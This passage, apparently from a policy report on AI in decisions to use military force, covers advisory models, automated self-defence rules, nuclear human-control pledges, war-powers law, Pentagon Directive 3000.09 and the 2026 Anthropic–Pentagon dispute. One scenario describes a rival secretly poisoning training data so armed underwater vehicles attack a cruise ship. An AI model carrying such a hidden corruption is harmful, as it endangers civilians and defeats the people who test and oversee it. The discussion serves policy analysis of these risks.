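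None of these studies measured whether an AI's advice changes a person's decision, which is what matters most about an adviser. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes an AI-enabled wargame that a university institute held with NATO defence attachés in November 2025, but the report is about AI as the opponent rather than as an adviser. The Army War College exercises gave people AI advice but had no comparison group working without it.

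An experiment could supply that comparison by randomly assigning experienced officials to teams that all face the border crisis. Some teams would get no extra advice, some a memo from a human staff and some a memo from the model. Suppose 20 per cent of the teams without extra advice ordered a strike, compared with 25 per cent of those with the staff memo and 40 per cent of those with the model's. With enough teams to rule out chance, this would show that the model's memo made officials more willing to use force, even though people made every decision. To find out whether the extra strikes were mistakes, the researchers would have to check how many of those teams had attacked forces that were only on exercise.

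## Decisions handed to machines in advance, and nuclear weapons

When a system only advises, somebody still has to give the order. In automated self-defence, such as the border battery set to return fire, the last human decision comes before the attack the system responds to.

### Deciding by writing a rule

The battery's rule might be to destroy any launcher across the border that fires at our territory. Whoever approves that rule has decided whether to use force in every future case it covers. The battery then decides whether the object on its radar is a launcher firing at our territory. In the threshold formula, the people who approve the rule set F, the harm from a mistaken strike, and M, the harm from a missed attack, while the machine supplies p.

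F and M can change after the rule is written. Suppose the government approves the rule when a mistaken strike would be nine times as bad as a missed attack, so the battery is set to fire when p is above 0.9. A month later the two countries are about to sign a peace treaty, and a mistaken strike would be 99 times as bad. The threshold should now be 0.99, but if the radar reports 0.95, the battery will still fire, even though the head of government would refuse. An officer could prevent this by raising the threshold in time, but only if someone thinks to do it.

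A rule also applies again and again. Suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of mistaking a harmless object for an attack, and it judges 1,000 objects a day. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistaken attack in 30 days is:

1 − 0.9999³⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

A leader might accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of error for a single strike in an emergency, but approving the rule means accepting that risk 30,000 times a month.

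How much a mistake matters depends on what the rule lets the system do. Missile defences mostly destroy incoming missiles, which is much less likely to start a war than bombing the place they came from. Even so, in March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar, and a British inquiry found that its criteria for identifying such missiles were too broad for the threat from Iraq. The battery's operators fired the Patriot, but they had very little time and relied on criteria that others had written long before.

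Cyber defences have a similar range of responses. Blocking hostile traffic affects mainly one's own network, while disabling the computers that sent it affects systems in another country. If the attacker has hijacked those computers, they may belong to a hospital in a third state. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) points out that automated attack tools can work across networks within seconds, and that investigators may be unable to reconstruct why a system behaved as it did. A government could then be in a conflict and unable to explain how it began.

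Poor communication, as well as speed, can be a reason to decide in advance. Uncrewed underwater vehicles may travel at a few knots for weeks, but radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so a vehicle that meets a foreign warship often can't receive instructions. Its owners have to program its response beforehand or rule out any use of force.

### Three mistaken starts to a war

Erskine and Miller introduce three scenarios by Ashley Deeks, an American law professor and former White House lawyer, in which armed underwater vehicles start fighting by mistake.

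In the case of the flawed system, a state has tested its vehicles in the usual way and sent them to guard its waters. Two foreign warships pass through lawfully. The vehicles malfunction, classify the passage as an imminent attack and sink both ships. The fault may be in the training data, the tests or an oversensitive trigger, and the developers may never find it.

In the poisoned system, a rival secretly corrupts the data used to train the vehicles to recognise threats. The vehicles mistake a cruise ship with 1,000 passengers for a warship about to attack, and fire missiles at it and at a naval centre in the country whose flag it flies. That country is not involved in the dispute between the other two.

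The competitive system can lead to an attack without a malfunction or sabotage. For example, one state's vehicles approach another's and use sonar to study them. The second group has learned to jam sonar, and does so. The first group has learned to answer jamming with warning shots, and the second has learned to fire at anything that shoots towards it, so the second group sinks the first. Each rule might look defensible to the people who approved it, but none of them chose the sequence that the rules produced together.

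Deeks asks how careful a state must have been to escape legal responsibility for such a mistake. Under one reading of the UN Charter, a state is responsible whenever it defends itself against an attack that did not exist, however careful it was. Under a more lenient one, an honest and reasonable error is excused. After the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States suggested that a factual mistake might not make it legally responsible, and several other governments, including Britain's and Germany's, seemed to agree. There is little state practice or scholarship on the question, and Deeks concludes only tentatively that a state must act in good faith and in an objectively reasonable way.

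Deeks thinks a reasonable state would train an automated system on good data, test it in realistic conditions and review whether it can obey the laws of war. The state would also demand very high confidence in the system's performance, pay friendly hackers to attack it and try it against a system playing the enemy. If governments think these extra checks go beyond what is reasonable, she would have them adopt a stricter standard, an "abundance of caution", that includes them. The state that fired would have to prove it had been careful enough.

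The owner of the flawed system might escape responsibility under the ordinary standard, but probably not under the stricter one, since thorough testing should have exposed the fault. If the rival corrupted the poisoned system's data before the final tests, a reasonable state would probably have noticed. If the rival broke in afterwards, the owner might plead force majeure, the legal term for an unforeseen event beyond a state's control. Both owners of the competitive systems were probably at fault. Deeks suggests that such an encounter might have counted as force majeure in 2015, but so many of these vehicles are now at sea that governments should expect them to meet.

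This approach examines the right people, those who built, tested and approved the system, because nobody made a decision at the moment of firing. Deeks says the same result would presumably follow if a state had used a decision-support system to initiate force. A government could not then excuse a war that began with bad software simply by showing that a minister had signed the order.

She also believes that the extra checks would very likely have prevented all three accidents. That seems optimistic for the competitive system, because a navy can practise against an ally's vehicles but doesn't know what rules a rival's follow. A court would also apply the standard years later, whereas the country that has lost two warships must decide within hours whether to believe the loss was an accident. Deeks says the state at fault should make contact immediately and perhaps share technical records,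 but its navy may not want to show a foreign government how its newest weapon works. The victim's leaders would also have to rely on evidence from the country that had just attacked them when deciding whether to go to war.

### Signing for a decision in advance

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes the advance control directive as a way to make the earlier decision responsibly. It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves. Commanders would likewise state in advance what they would refuse to let a machine do when they can't intervene.

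The commander would prepare the document with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. The simulation would run at a speed people can follow. It would slow down a cyber defence that acts in milliseconds so that the commander could examine each choice, and speed up an underwater patrol lasting weeks so that nobody's attention drifted. The finished document would describe the machine and its weaknesses, the conditions and missions it is authorised for, the commander's aims and tolerance of risk, who is responsible for which functions, and what the machine must record.

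Devitt argues that commanders can take moral responsibility only if they act freely, know the relevant facts and can foresee the consequences reasonably well. A commander whose staff had withheld bad test results would lack relevant facts, like a patient whose doctor had hidden a side effect. This standard is higher than that of most promises of human control, which require only a person's approval.

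Care directives have helped some patients, but, as Devitt acknowledges, a lot of evidence shows that they often fail to improve the outcomes that matter. Illnesses change quickly, and people struggle to imagine in advance the choices they will face. She replies that machines, unlike patients, can be restricted to a few functions and will not change their minds about the agreement.

That reliability is useful while events go as expected, but it can be dangerous when they don't. In January 1815 British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans two weeks after their negotiators had signed a peace treaty in Europe, because the news had not yet crossed the Atlantic. More than 2,000 men were killed, wounded or captured. Similarly, an underwater vehicle out of radio contact could carry out its directive after a ceasefire. An expiry date on the directive would reduce this risk but not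 remove it, since a ceasefire could come on the second day of a patrol, before the directive expired.

A directive could also tell the machine to hold fire and contact its commanders whenever it meets a situation the document does not cover. This is a good rule for an underwater vehicle, because the worst result is usually the loss of the vehicle. It suits missile defence less well, because holding fire might allow a missile to destroy a town. The rule works only if the machine can detect that the situation is new. The vehicles in Deeks's flawed system misclassified warships on a lawful passage as attackers. Their instructions covered attacks, so they would have fired without contacting anyone.

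Under Devitt's own conditions, the commander who signed the directive is not morally responsible for an event nobody could have foreseen, and a machine can't be. One could persuasively reply that the commander is responsible for sending an armed machine into a place known for surprises, but this supports keeping such machines unarmed in peacetime more than it supports writing longer directives. Devitt does not defend any particular weapon. She argues that if a state thinks one is justified, it should have to write down why, which would at least show investigators what the commander had considered.

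### What Petrov knew

Nuclear weapons create the strongest pressure to decide in advance, because a government may fear that an attack will kill its leaders before they can respond. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this situation. According to former Soviet officers, once the system was switched on, it would look for signs of nuclear explosions and of lost contact with the high command. If it found both, it would give a few officers in a bunker the authority to launch. Accounts differ on the details, but in most of them a person still had to act before a launch.

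Supporters of human control usually cite another Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov. *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026) suggests that he is the sort of person people have in mind when they ask for a human in the loop. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Petrov was on duty at a command centre near Moscow when satellites reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. The system gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Petrov reported a malfunction instead of an attack, and he was right. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently registered on the satellites as rocket flames.

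He later gave several reasons. He had learned to expect a first strike with hundreds of missiles, so an attack with five made no sense to him. He knew the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. Ground radar showed nothing, although it might not have been able to detect missiles yet.

Invented figures show how much it mattered that the system reported only five missiles. Suppose the chance of an American attack on any given night was 1 in 100,000, and the system would detect 99 per cent of real attacks and give a false alarm one night in 1,000. As with the flagged ships, most alarms would be false, and the probability of an attack given an alarm would be about 1 per cent. Suppose also that only 2 per cent of real attacks would begin with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would show that few. A false alarm would then be 25 times more likely than a real attack to show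 such a small number, so the probability of an attack would fall to about 0.04 per cent, or 1 in 2,500.

Petrov could make that kind of inference because he saw the number of missiles, knew which sensor had reported them and could ask about the radar. If software had instead combined everything and shown him one line, "attack under way, confidence 97 per cent", there would still have been a human in the loop, but he would not have known that there were five missiles or that all the evidence came from one new system. He could have rejected the warning only out of a general distrust of machines, which would have been just as likely to make him reject a true one.

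Good software might also have detected that there were few missiles and raised no alarm, but it would have had to learn to recognise a nuclear attack without any real examples. A CSIS article on AI in military command makes this point and warns that systems trained on simulated crises may produce false alarms that lead to escalation. The software's output would therefore depend on its designers' beliefs about how an enemy would attack as much as Petrov's judgement depended on his training.

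One lucky night does not show that people are reliable either. Petrov had trained as an engineer, and he believed that his colleagues, professional soldiers, would have reported an attack. He also had no authority to launch weapons. His job was to tell his superiors what the satellites had detected, so a promise to keep people in charge of the launch order would not have kept a person in his job.

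### What the nuclear promises cover

Erskine and Miller find that nuclear weapons are the only area where governments have begun to agree on limits to AI's role in decisions to use force. Most of the governments' promises are in four statements from 2022 to 2024, which differ in wording in a way that would have mattered to Petrov.

| Statement | Who made it | Does it cover the information behind the decision? |
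|---|---|---|
| Pledge at the 2022 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty | France, Britain and the United States | Yes |
| "Human in the loop" policy, 2022 and 2024 | The United States | Yes, including for a decision to stop |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | The United States and China | No, only the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Seoul Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | 61 states, without legal force | Yes |

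The American policy requires human involvement in every step "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision. It applies to decisions both to begin and to end the use of nuclear weapons, and the power to stop is an essential part of human policy control. The three-country pledge and the Seoul Blueprint also cover actions critical to informing and executing a decision. President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed only that people should control the decision to use the weapons. Their wording leaves out the steps that inform that decision, so either country could replace every officer in Petrov's role with software as long as a leader gave the final order.

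The broader promises are better but still vague. None defines which actions are "critical". An officer who reports a missile launch surely performs one, but a worker who labelled the images used to train the software may not. The promises also do not specify what the person has to do. The analyst who asked a chatbot about the Chinese ship was a human involved in informing a decision, and the false report still reached commanders. To preserve what Petrov contributed, a promise would have to guarantee that people see the evidence and can check it.

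Erskine and Miller add that there may be several loops. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, many of them rivals, and each may develop its own AI. In a crisis, the president, who alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons, might receive conflicting machine assessments, or a single summary that hides the disagreement. Receiving the conflicting assessments seems safer, since the president would at least know that they were uncertain.

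Promises about nuclear decisions don't cover AI's effects on the weapons themselves. Better sensors might find the submarines or mobile missile launchers that a country relies on to survive a first strike, and its leaders might then feel pressure to use them early. The encounter between Deeks's competitive vehicles would be far more dangerous if one of them fired on a submarine carrying nuclear missiles. Even if every government had kept its promise about nuclear launch, the one whose submarine was fired on would still have to decide whether it was under nuclear attack.

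### Where the promises stood in 2026

Russia has not joined any of the four statements. China attended the Seoul summit but did not endorse its blueprint, so its 2024 statement with the United States is its clearest commitment of the four. Outsiders have few ways to check whether China is keeping it. A study by Lora Saalman of the research institute SIPRI, summarised in the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *E-newsletter of the European Network of Independent Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Think Tanks* (2026), finds that China and India have published little about how they command their nuclear forces, while the United States has published a great deal.

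Even states that make these promises resist having other states write them into UN resolutions. In November 2025 a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia opposed it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full assembly adopted it in December, and RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that every nuclear weapon state abstained or voted against. A government can sincerely intend to keep people in control and still not want the assembly to supervise how it does so, but its rivals then have to rely on its word.

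States met in New York in April and May 2026 to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 members. An early draft of the final document called for people to keep effective control over nuclear weapons at all times. Many delegations supported this, and several wanted the text to explicitly mention decisions about using the weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026). A later version called for the "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" and for steps to reduce the risks of AI.

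On 21 May, a day before the conference ended, its president circulated a draft without either request. According to Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* (2026), the draft instead included a single reference to discussing the "risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies". The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) confirms that the final draft also left out human control.

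InDepthNews (2026) reports that Russia alone had opposed the language on AI in earlier drafts. That may be right, but *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) describes all five of the treaty's nuclear-weapon states working together to remove specific commitments on disarmament. The conference adopted no document, mainly because the United States and Iran could not agree on a sentence about Iran. Disagreement over AI did not cause the failure, and the phrase on human control had already been removed by then.

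The United States and China have made more progress with each other. At a summit in Washington in September, Xi called for AI to remain "under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. A working channel would help with accidents like those Deeks imagines, because a government that has sunk a ship by mistake needs a way to contact the other government.

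The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). As Bessent describes it, the agreement extends beyond nuclear weapons to any major operation, which the 2024 statement did not cover. But this is an American account, given in a television interview. Udinmwen (2026) also reports, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

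Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, had complained in September that the principle of a human in the loop had no agreed definitions and no means of holding anyone to account. Bessent's sentence has the same problem. It does not define a major operation, and a single shot from an automated battery might not count as one even if it started a war. It also does not specify when the human must be involved. The officer who switched the battery on a year earlier and the minister who approved its rule were both involved in the launch. If their involvement is enough, the agreement permits automated self-defence. If somebody has to decide after the facts are known, the agreement rules out any automatic response that amounts to a major operation, and both countries would have to say which of their systems are affected.

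## What law and military policy require of the human decision

Older law on the decision to go to war is more specific than Bessent's sentence, but governments wrote most of it long before AI advice existed.

### What a state has to show

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans states from threatening or using force against each other. A state may still use force with the Security Council's authorisation, or in self-defence, which Article 51 allows "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments also accept force against an attack that is about to happen. The classic test for this comes from a dispute over Britain's 1837 raid on an American steamer, the Caroline. US Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote that Britain had to show a danger that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Taken literally, the test allows force most readily when a leader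 has no time to question a computer's warning.

Customary international law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding, also requires self-defence to be necessary and proportionate. Force is necessary if nothing milder would stop the attack. In the border crisis, moving air defences forward might be enough to counter the launchers, in which case bombing them would be unnecessary and therefore illegal. Software that leaves the air defences off its list of options could hide the milder alternative that would make the bombing illegal.

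Force used in self-defence is proportionate if it does not go far beyond what stopping the attack requires. The word has a different meaning in the law on the conduct of war, which forbids a strike whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with its military advantage. Targeting software can help with this second test by estimating the deaths from each strike. But a cabinet could receive a list of 1,000 strikes, all correctly marked "proportionate", and still not know whether the whole campaign is a proportionate response to the attack.

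Courts seldom rule on whether a state had enough evidence to justify using force. In 2003 the International Court of Justice examined American attacks on Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988. The United States had blamed Iran for a missile that hit a tanker and a mine that damaged a warship. Some mines found nearby had serial numbers that matched Iranian ones, but the court called the evidence on the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". It also doubted that the attacks were necessary, partly because the United States had never complained to Iran about military activity on the platforms. The court set no percentage for proof, but a government whose only evidence was a program's estimate of 0.7 would presumably have had a weaker case than one with matching serial numbers.

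These rules assume that somebody knows the facts, has considered the alternatives and can give reasons afterwards, but they do not require that person to reason unaided. The Charter binds states and does not specify who within a state decides, so a government would not break it merely by letting software choose. The legality of the attack would depend on the same facts as if a cabinet had made the decision.

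Criminal law comes closer to requiring a human decider. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, only a person who can effectively control or direct a state's political or military action can commit the crime of aggression. That usually means a leader, and it excludes most analysts and programmers. The leader must also have known the facts that made the attack illegal. A president who believed a false AI report might therefore not be guilty, and neither might anyone who helped produce the report. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the court.

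### Who decides in the United States

The American Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander in chief. An early draft would have let Congress "make" war, but in 1787 James Madison and Elbridge Gerry proposed "declare" instead, to leave the president free to repel sudden attacks. An automated battery that repels sudden attacks has no constitutional power of its own, so any authority it has must come from the president through the chain of command.

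Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973, over President Richard Nixon's veto, so that the "collective judgment" of Congress and the president would apply to sending American forces into hostilities. The president must consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance" and report within 48 hours of sending forces in without a declaration of war. Unless Congress approves, the president must withdraw the forces after 60 days, or 90 if a safe withdrawal takes longer.

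The report to Congress must cover the reasons for using force, the legal authority and the estimated scope and duration of the fighting, but it need not explain how anyone arrived at the estimate. If a model forecast a war of four to five weeks, Congress could receive that estimate without learning that it came from a model. Collective judgement is also worth less if both branches rely on the same machine assessment.

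Machines may also weaken the resolution by reducing the risk to American forces. In 2011 President Barack Obama's administration argued that American operations in Libya, which had continued past 60 days, were not "hostilities", partly because American forces faced little risk of casualties and were not exchanging fire with the enemy. Lawyers disputed this at the time. If the argument is right, a president could run a long campaign with uncrewed aircraft without starting the 60-day clock.

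Presidents have often questioned whether the resolution binds them, and Congress has rarely managed to enforce it. Senator Mark Kelly voted against this year's defence bill partly over the Iran war. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes that war as begun in defiance of Congress. Congress would find it even harder to enforce a rule about the president's software than to enforce its own part in the decision.

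### Directive 3000.09

The best-known American rule on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

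The phrase does not require a human in the loop. American diplomats have explained at UN talks in Geneva that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, and that human judgement includes earlier decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A captain who switches on a gun that shoots down incoming missiles has probably exercised enough judgement, but one who releases an armed drone to search a city for a week may not have. The directive does not set a threshold between these cases, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. Some flexibility is sensible because weapons differ so much, but it makes violations hard to prove.

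Much of the directive's practical effect comes from requiring senior officials to review and approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some supervised defences of ships and bases against sudden attack are exempt, and the directive does not cover cyber capabilities. These exceptions cover much automated self-defence, including the automatic cyber responses that Erskine and Miller worry about.

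The directive does not cover decision support because the directive's purpose is to prevent "unintended engagements", in which a weapon attacks something nobody meant to attack. When a person approves a strike that software recommended, the strike counts as that person's choice, however bad the information was. At Minab, American officers apparently meant to hit the building, because their records listed it as military. The directive also would not have covered the chatbot in the Chinese ship case, because a chatbot is not a weapon.

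The Pentagon's general AI principles, adopted in 2020, do cover advisory software. Under them, staff should use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for AI systems. But the principles are much less detailed than the directive, and both are instructions to the defence department that don't cover how a president should use advice in deciding whether to go to war.

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* (NSPM-11) of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the text every year. The deadline was 3 September, and the 2023 wording stays in force until a new version replaces it. The revision is supposed to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". A system could meet that standard by carrying out the orders of an officer who approves everything in two seconds,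 so the standard is no substitute for requiring human judgement.

Autonomous weapons are also difficult to define. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) warns that nobody can agree on what the term means, though the title indicates that the Pentagon's definitions need only an update. If a revised definition covered any system that chooses targets, even when a person must approve them, Maven might fall within the directive for the first time. The directive would still cover only how, when and where to use force.

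### British, Australian and NATO wording

American allies use similar phrases, but some of their policies reach further into advice.

| Text | What it asks of people | Does it cover advisory software? |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force | No |
| British AI policy (2022) | "Context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons, and clear human responsibility for all military AI | Yes, through its general principles |
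| Australian paper on autonomous weapons (2019) | Control at each stage from design to use | No |
| NATO principles (2021) | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility | Yes |

Britain's defence ministry says it opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement. "Context-appropriate" is as flexible as the American "appropriate", and "involvement" may require less than "judgment", since a person can be involved without thinking about the decision. However, the ministry's other principles apply to all its AI, and they include understanding how a system works and defining how people control it. A November 2024 rulebook also requires each major part of the ministry to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. That officer could, for example, ask why a planning tool never suggests waiting.

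Australia's paper for the same UN talks in Geneva describes a "system of control" in which legal review, testing, training, rules of engagement and targeting procedures each restrain a weapon before it fires. This avoids relying entirely on the person who fires the weapon. But people at each stage can assume that those at another stage have done the checking, as some users of Maven reportedly did.

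NATO's principles apply to any AI application, so they cover the alliance's version of Maven. But the decision to go to war belongs to NATO's members. They make joint decisions by consensus, and under the alliance's treaty each member chooses what action it considers necessary to help an ally under attack. NATO staff could follow every principle when preparing a threat assessment, but the 32 member governments would then use it under their own rules.

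None of the four texts would stop a head of government from adopting a model's recommendation without reading it. A defence ministry could hardly write a rule against this for its own superiors, so a legislature or the leader's own office would have to write it.

### The gap in international agreements

International agreements have the same gap. Erskine and Miller call it a "regulatory blind spot" because negotiators focus on AI used in combat and have rarely discussed AI that helps a state decide whether to use force. A UN expert group and a 2023 General Assembly resolution both dealt only with autonomous weapons.

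Erskine and Miller offer several reasons. Software that advises a cabinet does not seem to be part of the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to destroying it, although its advice can lead to a war with thousands of kill chains. The same model can also write a trade ministry's briefings, so it doesn't look like a subject for arms control. Governments deliberate about going to war in secret and regard the decision as a sovereign matter. And because the use of AI in the war-room is still largely a prediction, diplomats can easily put the issue off. Secrecy seems the hardest of these to overcome, because even a government that lets a rival's inspectors count its missiles will not let them read what its president asked a model before a war.

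The first attempt at a broad agreement was the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States led and 51 countries had signed by November 2023. It asks senior officials to oversee high-consequence uses "including, but not limited to" weapons, and asks states to train users against automation bias. Those clauses could apply to a model that advises on war, so Erskine and Miller read the declaration a little too narrowly when they say it deals only with weapons and the law on the conduct of war. But it has no legal force and doesn't mention the decision to start a war.

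The 2024 Seoul Blueprint goes further, even without its clause on nuclear weapons. It lists command and control and intelligence among the things AI may change. The risks it lists include miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict, and it includes the UN Charter, which governs when a state may use force, in the relevant law. Erskine and Miller say it only "inches into" the subject, and they are right, because it identifies the danger without asking governments to do anything specific about it.

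In December 2024 the UN General Assembly, in Resolution 79/239, asked the secretary-general to collect views on military AI, with a specific focus on "areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". The resulting report, in June 2025, summarised the replies from governments and others and listed existing and proposed rules. At the end of 2025 the assembly arranged for governments to continue with informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. These exchanges can show which governments think the subject needs rules, but they do not oblige any government to adopt them.

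The third summit in the series that produced the Seoul Blueprint took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Of the 85 countries attending, only 35 endorsed its principles, which affirmed human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and called for clear chains of command, testing and training. China and the United States did not endorse them, although the United States had led the 2023 declaration and supported the Seoul text.

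### The Pentagon and Congress in 2026

American policy at home had already turned towards faster adoption of AI. In January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect systems. One of its projects develops AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The strategy also gave officials 180 days to write permission for "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts.

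NSPM-11 orders the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" (quoted by O'Shaughnessy and Oyer), but it also requires safeguards. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the White House promises systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable". Small Wars Journal reports that commanders at every level remain personally accountable for upholding the memorandum's ban on unauthorised surveillance, censorship and ideological bias. These duties concern the treatment of citizens more than the quality of advice on war. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, note that the memorandum places accountability inside the military chain of command instead of with outside regulators. Officers know the systems better than a regulator would, but they also answer to the people who want the systems in service quickly.

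Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They were concerned that AI produces targets faster than people can authenticate them, the same problem the hurried reviewers had in the earlier example. The hearing came after Minab and focused on targeting, so it dealt more with how to fight a war than with whether to start one.

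In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into statute, so that a defence secretary could no longer remove it by revising a directive. The bill would also require systems to let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". O'Shaughnessy and Oyer say this would in effect override the president's instruction to rewrite Directive 3000.09. At the same time, the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

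The draft makes the old phrase more precise. According to the Arms Control Association, it would require that people be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down, and that the system record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. Such records could have helped investigators at Minab. The Pentagon would also keep a database of failures and near misses. The near-boarding of the Chinese ship should be included if officials count an ordinary chatbot as a military system.

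Testing would fall to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds. If the cut is made, the office might have to rely on suppliers' own test results, which would make the requirement to test against "adaptive adversaries" weaker than it seems.

The draft would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. For non-nuclear force, the clauses that the Arms Control Association describes concern weapons, operators and targets, but none specifically addresses a model that advises the president or the joint chiefs on whether to attack. The phrase "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" is broad enough to include that decision, but it would change little about it, because a president who follows a model's advice without question is still responsible for the war.

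The June clauses come from a committee draft, so they show what senators on the committee wanted, which may differ from what Congress finally enacts. The House passed its own version of the bill in July. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include robust limits in the final version. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text negotiated between the two chambers on 8 December.

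### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The companies that make the models can set their own conditions where the law has gaps, but many have recently given them up. Erskine and Miller record that OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, while keeping one on weapons, and that Google removed its promise not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. Anthropic kept two conditions, which led to a long dispute.

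Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that in later negotiations the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. After the talks failed, Trump told federal agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that bars contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

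Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Elected leaders, unlike a company's executives, answer to voters and Congress for a war. A vague condition on the use of a company's AI might also force a commander to settle an argument with the supplier during an attack, for example over whether a drone swarm was "fully autonomous". Pentagon officials said Anthropic's conditions were unnecessary because mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and they had no wish to build weapons without human involvement.

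Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that the law did not yet adequately address. He also agreed that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. If the Pentagon had no plans for either use, accepting Anthropic's conditions would have restricted it little, but Anthropic would also have given up little by relying on the Pentagon's word.

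Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two separate legal powers to designate it a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that the judge found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) calls the decision a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. Press Rundown reports that the majority thought the department had sufficient grounds to consider keeping Claude in its systems a security risk. Anthropic disagreed and was considering a further challenge.

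Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. The second affects more than Anthropic's own contract. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports lawyers' advice that defence contractors consider whether to stop using the company's products entirely. Neither ruling settles who should set limits on military AI, since a government can have good reasons to reject a supplier's conditions and still be wrong to call the supplier a security risk.

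Anthropic's conditions were a weak limit on the decision to use force because neither concerned going to war. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report that American forces used Claude in the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and again on the first day of the war with Iran, a day after Trump's order to stop using it. The Pentagon could also turn to other suppliers, whose chatbots are available on its own portal.

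A supplier would have more power over a government that could not replace it, which NSPM-11 is meant to prevent. Contracts must prohibit suppliers from disabling, degrading or materially changing a system without approval, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" against the policy. Small Wars Journal notes that agencies can grant waivers of up to a year. The waivers suggest that officials expect some suppliers to be hard to drop.

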